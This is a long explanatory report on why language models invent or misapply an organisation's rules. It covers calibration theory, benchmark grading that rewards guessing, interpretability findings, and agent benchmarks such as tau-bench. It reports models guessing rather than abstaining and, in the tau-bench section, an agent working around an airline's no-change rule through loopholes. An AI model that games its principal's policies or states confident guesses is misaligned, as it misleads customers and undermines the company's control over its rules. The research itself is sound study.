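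But this shop's limit is 21 days. A calibrated model that answers in the same proportions as the text, and never abstains, will answer "21 days" 3% of the time and be wrong the other 97%. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model will answer "30 days" and be wrong every time. It could still be well calibrated in the everyday sense, because it would assign 60% probability to an answer that is right for 60% of shops. Calibration is an average over many shops, so it doesn't make the answer right for the one the customer is asking about. A test on typical shops would also overstate the model's accuracy for any shop with unusual terms.

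The main step of the proof still applies. If nothing in the training text or the context depends on the shop's actual limit, the answer can't depend on it either. A larger model may predict the common practice more accurately, but that does not help it identify which shops are exceptions.

How far this applies depends on how arbitrary the rule is. Uzunoglu and colleagues contrast the year in which *The Shining* was published, which a model must learn from text, with the fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which follows from a rule. Organisational rules can combine both kinds of fact. If a law required every shop to accept returns for at least 14 days, a model that knew the law could rule out a ten-day limit without seeing the shop's terms, but it could not tell whether the shop had chosen 14, 21 or 30 days.

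The theory also assumes that the training text is true, so the singleton rate does not indicate how often a model will repeat an outdated rule.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

News articles and some research papers say that language models will always hallucinate. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue for this using the theory of what computers can calculate. They count any difference between a model's output and a computable "ground truth" function as a hallucination, and show that no language model can learn every computable function. A model used as a general problem solver must therefore sometimes be wrong.

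A common way to prove such results is a diagonal argument. If we number all the possible models and all the questions, we can define a ground truth in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this work that models cannot fully prevent their own hallucinations and need outside help such as retrieval or human checks. That advice may be sensible, but the proof supports it only weakly. It shows that every model will answer some question wrongly, but not that people ask such questions, and it gives no error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that hallucinations are inevitable but argues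 that they need not be common enough to matter.

Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim. They point out that anyone could combine a database of questions and answers with a calculator to make a system that gives the chemical symbol for gold, adds 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to any question it can't answer. This system never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in their sense, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its answers than in ordinary text. In their view, only calibrated base models must make errors. In a talk about this work, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

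The disagreement is partly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the ground truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when a definite answer exists. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, so both results can be true. In its summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

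Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, makes this trade-off precise. A system that always abstains is never wrong, so the useful question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. For some sets of questions there is a strict limit. For example, no program can say "yes" to every statement that a standard theory of arithmetic proves and "no" to every statement that it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the others. No such limit applies where an algorithm can settle every question. A shop's return terms are such a domain, since a program could look them up in a short list. Computability theory therefore doesn't prevent a program from answering correctly about returns, as long as it has the list.

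Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. In the framework of Kalai and Vempala's first paper, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not solve the problem if the model still innovates. The repeating model in Kalai's lecture avoids hallucination because it never says anything new.

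This result assumes that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. It also leaves out prompts. A support chatbot with the shop's current terms in its context can correctly state a limit that was never in its training data, because it can read the limit in the terms. The result is more relevant to a chatbot without the terms.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a more abstract task, in which an algorithm has to keep producing new strings of an unknown language. For some collections of languages, the algorithm can succeed only if it is allowed a certain rate of errors, and for at least one collection it can't succeed at any allowed rate below 100%. A support chatbot doesn't face this task, because it doesn't need to keep producing new rules.

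Even given these results, a shop's chatbot that lacks the refund terms can say that it doesn't know and pass the customer to a person instead of inventing a refund period. DeepSeek-V3 could also have said that it didn't know, since the prompt asked for Kalai's birthday only if the model knew it, but it gave a date each time. Kalai and colleagues think that this guessing persists after post-training largely because most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know".

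## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

During post-training, developers can teach a model to say when it does not know, and many do. But the tests they use to compare models encourage guessing.

### How grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0. A random date given as a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever information the model has about the answer. The number of possible answers is finite and at least one of them is right, so at least one has a probability above zero.

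In an exam with no penalty for mistakes, students score better on average by guessing than by leaving a question blank. Suppose two language models know the same facts, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses. On a test scored this way, the guessing model will get the higher score on average, although it also makes many more false statements. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and the version to release, so guessing can persist even if nobody meant to encourage it.

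Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that were prominent in mid-2025. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model's repair to a program either passes the tests or fails. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. The rating model is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. A model that says it doesn't know a refund period could therefore score lower than one that makes up an answer.

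Some of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers. One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration alongside accuracy, but calibration does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

The survey shows that the incentive exists, but it can't show how much of any model's guessing results from it. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards used to select them stopped updating in 2025. The people who rate answers during post-training also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model, a program trained to predict their ratings, learns the same preference. Models might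 therefore keep guessing even if every benchmark changed its grading.

A model's accuracy can reveal little about how often it gives false answers. In OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

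A later run in the revised paper had similar results, with an accuracy of 20.6% for o4-mini and 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, which had led earlier because it guessed more often.

### A stated confidence target

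Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the questions in existing tests. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for a guess with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so guessing is worthwhile only above the stated confidence.

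Suppose the shop's chatbot has no return terms and gives "30 days" a probability of 60%, because 60% of the shops in its training text have that limit. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, which matches a target of two thirds; the revised version has 3.) Under ordinary grading, the guess scores 0.6 points on average. Under the confidence target, it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so the chatbot would do better by saying that it doesn't know.

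The result would be different if 80% of shops allowed 30 days. A well-calibrated model would give that answer a probability of 80%, and guessing it would earn 0.2 points on average. The model would therefore answer "30 days", and customers of this shop, whose limit is 21 days, would still get a false answer. A confidence target can stop guesses whose probability falls below it, but not a confident guess about a shop that is an exception.

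India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT penalised wrong answers, as have some tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores best under some penalties and one that guesses more scores best under others, and developers have no agreed way to choose between them. Stating the penalty could let a single model adjust how readily it answers and do best at every setting.

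In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether penalising wrong answers would change which methods look worthwhile. They put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four models and tried a simple way of reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows results under ordinary grading, with the wrong answers worked out from their reported scores with and without a 1-point penalty.

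| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced errors for every model, and by about two thirds for three of them. It also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how they would be scored, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty tested, including zero. (At zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

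Such a check catches guesses that vary, like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, but it can miss a wrong answer about an organisation's rules. If a model answers "30 days" every time, its two answers agree and the false limit passes the check.

Stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more often as the target rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had never answered. They were overconfident, answering many questions on which their chance of being right was below the target.

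Post-training may contribute to guessing. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning, which optimises a different objective from the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers have changed their methods since.

### Internal signals for familiar names

The grading argument concerns what developers reward. Other researchers have looked inside models to see what makes them answer one question and decline another.

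Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others. They found a group of features that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions something the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" did not have that effect, so Claude declined to say which sport Batkin plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

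The same error can occur without any interference. If the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person, the "known entity" features may still suppress the default, and the model then produces a plausible answer. In one example, the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Features for a known name were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

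Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in smaller models whose weights are public. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into a small number of patterns from a large stock. Across all four types of entity, some patterns were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one pattern responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

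To test whether the patterns affected answers, the researchers strengthened or removed them while the model was running. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known player. Removing that pattern's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested.

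The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the patterns they found changed how the chat version behaved. Apparently, the model learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and post-training taught it to use that distinction to decline questions.

### A familiar company and an unfamiliar rule

None of these experiments involved an organisation's rules, so applying their results to a refund period is an inference. Suppose the shop belongs to a famous chain. The training text may contain a great deal about the chain's founder, branches and advertising but not its current return limit. The chain's name could then activate features for a known entity and suppress the default refusal, just as Karpathy's name did. The model would then answer, and its most probable answer would be "30 days". If asked about an obscure shop whose return limit was also missing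 from the training text, the model might say "I don't know" instead.

Cursor's support bot, Sam, could have gone wrong in this way too, since the product was already popular when Sam wrote about a one-device rule. Nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

Some later work supports the idea that a familiar name can lead a model to give an unreliable answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied a family of Polish language models and found that signals of familiarity with a name are separate from whether the model's facts about it are reliable. The signals distinguished known names from real but unknown ones almost perfectly. A smaller check on two Gemma 4 models gave similar results. However, the tests of the models' answers covered only athletes.

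*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models questions in which they had to choose between scientists. It attributes their errors to learned associations between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution. Fame alone does not explain the results. The paper measured fame by the traffic, length and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. If models simply preferred famous names, they should have made more errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, but they made fewer. With one GPT model at high reasoning effort, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. If learned associations cause such errors, a model might be more likely to invent a return limit for a chain known for generous returns than for an equally famous chain known for low prices.

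A model may answer a question even when the name in it is unfamiliar. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with questions about invented subjects, such as which constellation contains a star called "Bolo-03459". The models often answered, but how often depended on the kind of fact requested. For some kinds of fact, a single linear formula can turn the model's representation of any subject into a representation of the answer. The better such a formula worked, the more the models hallucinated, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This may be because the formula gives a plausible answer even when the model has no specific information about the subject.

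To test the inference for organisational rules, researchers could invent new return limits for a famous chain, an obscure shop and a fictional shop, leave the limits out of the context, and count how often a model states a limit anyway. If the inference is right, the model should do so most often for the famous chain.

### How often current models answer wrongly

A closed-book test gives a model no documents or web search, so it measures what the model learned in training and whether it declines to answer when it does not know. One such test is *AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis. Its original version had 6,000 questions in six areas, including business, law and health. A language model generated the questions from authoritative sources.

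The test reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention does not lower it. The hallucination rate counts only the questions that the model does not answer correctly. It is the share of these that the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer.

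When the test appeared in November 2025, only three leading models had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives their hallucination rates as 64% and 81%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly, or about 49% of all questions.

Models have improved greatly since then. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting had the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The 12-point difference means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The gain since 2025 is probably larger than it looks, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

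Those 12 wrong answers in every 100 come from the 21 questions the model did not get right, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. This figure is more relevant to a shop whose terms the model has never seen, because the model can't answer any question about those terms from knowledge. The rate may not carry over exactly, since the test asks about published facts and a model may treat questions about one shop's terms differently.

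Other current models guess much less often. Two versions of Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, had hallucination rates of 4%. A company that expects customers to ask about rules missing from its documents might therefore prefer a model with a low rate, even if it isn't the most accurate. But the rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a small model can do well at this because its limits can be easier to judge. If it knows no Māori, it can simply say so when someone asks a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough.

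The SimpleQA results are dated, because newer models from the same developers have since replaced the four in the table above. Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate of the four, but it abstained on only about 1% of questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

When a reasoning model spends more effort on intermediate steps before answering a closed-book question, the extra effort seems to affect mainly whether it answers at all. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models' answers at different levels of effort. When Grok-3 mini reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, it hallucinated less, but in 93.1% of the cases where a hallucination disappeared, the model had abstained instead of finding the right answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hallucinated more when it reasoned for longer,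 and 95.0% of the new false answers were to questions it had previously declined.

Newer tests also show no steady benefit from reasoning. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others. The reasoning models were better at abstaining when asked whether the thing existed, but worse when the question assumed it did. Customers tend to ask the second kind of question, such as "How long is the members' return period?", which assumes there is one. More reasoning did not make the problem worse, though, and gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low.

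*HalluWorld* (2026) used artificial worlds in which the researchers controlled what was true, so its results concern reading and inference more than memory. GPT-5.5 gave false answers in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning turned off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the highest setting, mostly because of questions about causes.

Reasoning can help a model notice that it has not been given the shop's return terms and say so. But the model might equally reason that most shops allow 30 days and that this one probably does too.

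### The cost of refusing

A chatbot that declines half of its questions makes few false statements, but customers want answers and will stop using it. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about many kinds of entities, GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%.

Abstaining does not always reduce the number of correct answers. In the same test, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the correct description of 38.80% of the entities. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, and the difference was almost entirely due to Llama's abstentions.

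However, simple instructions to abstain can also make models decline questions they could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such instructions on older OpenAI models with 50 items. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped hallucinating altogether, but they also declined 10% of the items they could have answered. Although the test is small, an organisation would want to measure how often its chatbot does this before adopting such an instruction, since customers should get an answer when the rule they ask about is in the context.

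How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. A company can use their formula to make a rough estimate of how confident its chatbot should be before answering. If a correct answer saves $5 of staff time and a false one costs an average of $15 in refunds and complaints, the penalty is 3 times the gain, so the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a mistake costs $650, about the damages that Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, the penalty is 130 times the gain and the threshold rises to about 99.2%.

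A guess about an arbitrary refund period is unlikely to reach 99.2%, so on these figures the chatbot should decline to answer whenever it lacks the terms. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells users how to find reliable information themselves. When the shop's chatbot declines, it could still help by linking to the page with the terms.

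## Airline agents with the rules in front of them

A model can break a company's policy even when the complete policy is in its context. Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark Yao and colleagues introduced in June 2024. It tests agents, which are language models that can use software tools, for example to look up or cancel a booking. The agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and has to follow that company's written rules.

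### How a task works

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks and the retail part has 115. At the start of each task, the agent receives the policy and a set of tools that read or change the company's database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. The agent succeeds only if the two match.

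In one airline task, a customer's flight has been delayed. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent may compensate a customer for a delay with a certificate, a kind of voucher, but only after the customer has changed or cancelled the reservation. This customer wants to do neither, so a correct agent looks up the customer and the booking and offers no compensation. An agent that issues a $150 certificate has misapplied an exception by reacting to the delay alone.

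τ-bench grades agents by checking the database, so an agent can tell a customer something false about the rules and still pass if the records end up right. The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether agents act on the rules, and only indirectly measures how often they hallucinate.

### Succeeding every time

Many customers make the same request, and an airline needs its agent to handle all of them correctly. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that eight all succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Coding tests often use the similarly named pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

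To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Comparing pass^1 with pass^8 also shows whether an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. An agent with an even chance of solving each task on every attempt also has a pass^1 of 50%, but its pass^8 is only about 0.4%. A company could give people the tasks the first agent always fails, but this would not work for the second agent, which might fail at any task.

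In the first tests in 2024, an agent running on GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was under 25%, but those scores are now outdated.

### What the written policy adds

Yao and colleagues also ran the tasks with the policy text removed but the tools still available. GPT-4o's success rate fell by roughly 22 percentage points on the airline tasks and only about 4 points on the retail tasks. The retail rules are close to what anyone would expect of an online shop, so the model could often do the right thing without reading them. The airline's rules are more arbitrary. For example, a customer may pay for a booking with at most one certificate, one credit card and three gift cards, and a model can't learn those limits from general experience of customer service.

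A good score on conventional rules is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the policy it was given. The shop with the 21-day return limit would learn more by testing its chatbot on that limit than on rules that most shops share.

### Faults in the answer key

Some of the early failures came from errors in the benchmark's answer key, whose writers had apparently made the kind of mistake that the test was meant to catch. The original key for the delayed flight included the $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task. In another task, the key charged a customer for a bag that should have been free.

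Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task and found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. A simulated customer might be told to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and only one counted as correct in the answer key. They estimated that wrong answers in the key had limited scores to roughly 70% in the airline tasks and 92% in retail. They corrected the key, clarified the instructions and tested three models of the time on both versions.

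| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 scored lowest of the three models on the original airline tasks and highest on the corrected ones, so an airline choosing by the original scores would have rejected the best model. Part of the improvement probably came from the clearer instructions, which made the tasks easier as well as fairer.

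Princeton University's leaderboard is stricter and drops the faulty airline tasks, leaving 26 of the 50. Its page on this cleaned set, *Benchmark*, lists accuracies from 32.1% to 83.1% for 13 agents. According to *TAU-bench Airline*, the leaderboard's maintainers withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the test.

### Reminding a model of a rule it already has

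Even on the corrected airline tasks, GPT-5 failed about one time in five. Cuadron and colleagues suspected that models lose track of the policy as a conversation grows longer. Models often make poor use of material in the middle of a long context, and an agent may also act on details that the customer has since changed.

The researchers tested a remedy on Qwen3-Thinking. Whenever the model was about to change the database, a second model inserted a short summary of the most important rules. Success on the corrected airline tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.0%. The policy was already in the context, so the summary added no new information and only repeated the rules just before the decision. They also trimmed the conversation history in this test, so the reminder may not account for the whole gain.

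The researchers then had the agent describe each change in plain words and ask the simulated customer to confirm it. With both this step and the reminder, success reached 78.7%. In retail, either measure alone raised the score from 66.9% to about 81%, but using both gave only 77.7%. A company could try the reminder without retraining its model, but the retail results suggest that adding safeguards does not always help.

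Asking the customer for confirmation catches only some errors. A customer can notice that the agent has picked the wrong flight, but one who is offered a $150 certificate has little reason to object and may not know that the policy rules it out.

### When an agent finds a way around a rule

In November 2025 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed some airline tasks because it read the policy more closely than the people who wrote the answers. The airline did not allow changes to basic economy bookings, so the answer key listed refusal as the correct response. But the policy let customers change cabin class, and tickets in other classes could be changed, so Claude upgraded the customer's cabin first and then changed the flights. Anthropic's announcement, which the blogger dave-engineer quotes in *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), called this solution "insightful (and legitimate)".

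Anthropic's longer technical report on the model was less favourable. In the passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, it calls the upgrade a loophole and describes a second one, in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as different from modifying a booking. The model seemed to be looking for ways to help customers in difficult circumstances.

It is hard to say who was right. Cuadron and colleagues treat cancelling and rebooking as compliant in their corrected answers for other airline tasks, and in one case they restate the policy as an instruction to upgrade a basic economy ticket first. Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy included an explicit statement that its purpose was to prevent any route to a modification. The original rule prohibited an action without giving the purpose. A company with a similar rule would need to decide whether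 it objects to the change itself or only to making it for free.

### Later versions and current scores

τ²-bench, released in 2025, added tasks in which an agent helps customers of a telephone company. The customer also has to act, for example by restarting a phone or changing its settings, as Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* explains. (Sierra, which sells customer service agents, develops the benchmark.) These tasks soon became too easy to separate the best models. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* gave the top score as 99.3%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model led the retail tasks with 91.9%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*.

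The next version, which Sierra announced in *τ³-Bench*, included corrections from outside reviewers, among them Cuadron's group at Amazon and staff at Anthropic. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods that uses the benchmark, reports more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. Scores from before and after these fixes are not comparable.

τ³-Bench also includes a much harder test. In the airline and retail tasks, the policy is one document that the agent receives at the start. In the new banking tasks, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, describe, the rules are spread over 698 documents about an invented bank's accounts, cards and procedures. The agent has to search for them. It even has to find some of its tools there, because only the documents mention them. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same tasks to study how agents learn from feedback,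 regards this as typical of how companies use agents.

When the test appeared in March 2026, the best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the 97 tasks. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best score has roughly doubled in nine months, though Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself and its set-up may differ from the original.

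An agent can fail these tasks because it never found the right documents. To separate that from misuse of the rules, Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents each task required, about 19 on average, which two reviewers had checked were sufficient. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still solved only 39.7% of the tasks, compared with 24.7% when it had to search. These results are from early 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

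Without the bank's documents, agents solved about 2% of the tasks. That 2% comes from two tasks in which the right response was to avoid inventing information missing from the documents. The result is less informative than Yao and colleagues' test without the policy, because removing the documents also removed the tools those documents mention.

Putting every relevant rule in the context did not solve the problem either. When the researchers included all 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the best success rate was about 12%, lower than when the agent searched the documents.

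The agents were more consistent than their low scores suggest. GPT-5.2 with one of the search methods solved 24.7% of tasks on a single attempt and 13.4% on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.4% on all four. The agent could therefore solve some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever.

### What the banking agents got wrong

Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failed attempts by cause, so the percentages are approximate. In about 14.5% of failures, the agent misjudged how the bank's products and rules interacted. One customer wanted the highest interest on savings. Some documents advertised a bonus rate for customers who combined a savings account with a particular credit card. Other accounts paid more without a bonus, but many agents recommended the advertised combination.

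About 5% of failures involved the order of the steps. For example, a customer asked to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejected a higher limit while a dispute was pending, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer had mentioned them. In about another 4% of failures, the agent believed what the customer said. In one case, the customer claimed that a dispute had been approved, and the agent paid out the credit without checking, although the system showed that the dispute was still under review.

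The largest group, about 23%, combined inefficient searches with unjustified assumptions. When asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed that the customer meant credit cards. Other accounts had referral bonuses too, so a good employee might have asked which kind the customer meant.

Each of these errors is a reasonable habit applied in the wrong place. Customers usually want things done in the order they ask, and they usually tell the truth. The banking results can't show that habits from training caused the errors, because the tasks are long and an agent can go wrong in many ways. Shorter questions are better for testing this.

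### Everyday questions with a trap

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper that compared scientists by fame, uses this question to introduce a test called TrapQA. One part has 500 everyday questions, each with two possible answers. A familiar cue suggests one answer, but a condition stated in the question rules it out. The researchers took the cues from a database of word associations, and a GPT model wrote the scenarios.

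One question is about what an employee should give the payroll office when reporting a toll error. Payroll scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund, so the employee should give payroll a copy. One of the tested models chose the original, perhaps because people so often have to hand in original receipts to get money back.

Gemini answered 3.6% of the 500 questions wrongly, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The models were versions from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. For 211 of the questions, at least one of the four models gave a wrong answer. This happened with 38 of the 69 questions about documents for rebates, warranties and refunds. The researchers warn that they did not design the categories for comparison, so this doesn't show that refund questions are especially difficult.

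These questions are closer to applying an organisation's rules than most tests of factual knowledge are, because the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer. They are also deliberately tricky, so the error rates don't show how often a support chatbot would make such a mistake.

### Facts that a model knows but does not use

The other part of TrapQA tests whether models can tell similar scientists apart. Each of its 2,925 questions names two people, gives a short biography that could fit either, and then adds a fact that rules one out. For instance, a description that fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein might end with the fact that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The correct answer is then Fermi, but a model may still answer "Einstein" because so much text connects Einstein with relativity.

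The models had no web search and saw only the names and the description. Their error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with little reasoning to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini helped write the questions, so it may not be fair to compare its low rate with the others.

The researchers also asked each model two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low reasoning setting answered both correctly for 76% of the items, yet it chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. Across the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of its errors, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%.

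More reasoning helped some models a great deal. Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2% at the high setting, and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. GPT-5.2 barely improved, and Gemini got slightly worse.

Supplying the facts worked much better. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. This is somewhat encouraging for a company, since it suggests that models usually rely on relevant facts when the context states them clearly. But the profiles agreed with what the models had learned, so the result may not hold for a rule that doesn't, such as a 21-day return limit.

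These errors are hard to detect from the model's behaviour. The researchers tried several detectors on a small Llama model and measured how often each ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy, the 2024 *Nature* paper's method of checking whether answers vary, scored 0.53. The model was often confident in its wrong answers, so they varied little. A detector that compared the finished answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99. For a support chatbot, the equivalent would be a program that checks each reply against the written rule before the customer sees it.

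### When a common association outweighs a stated condition

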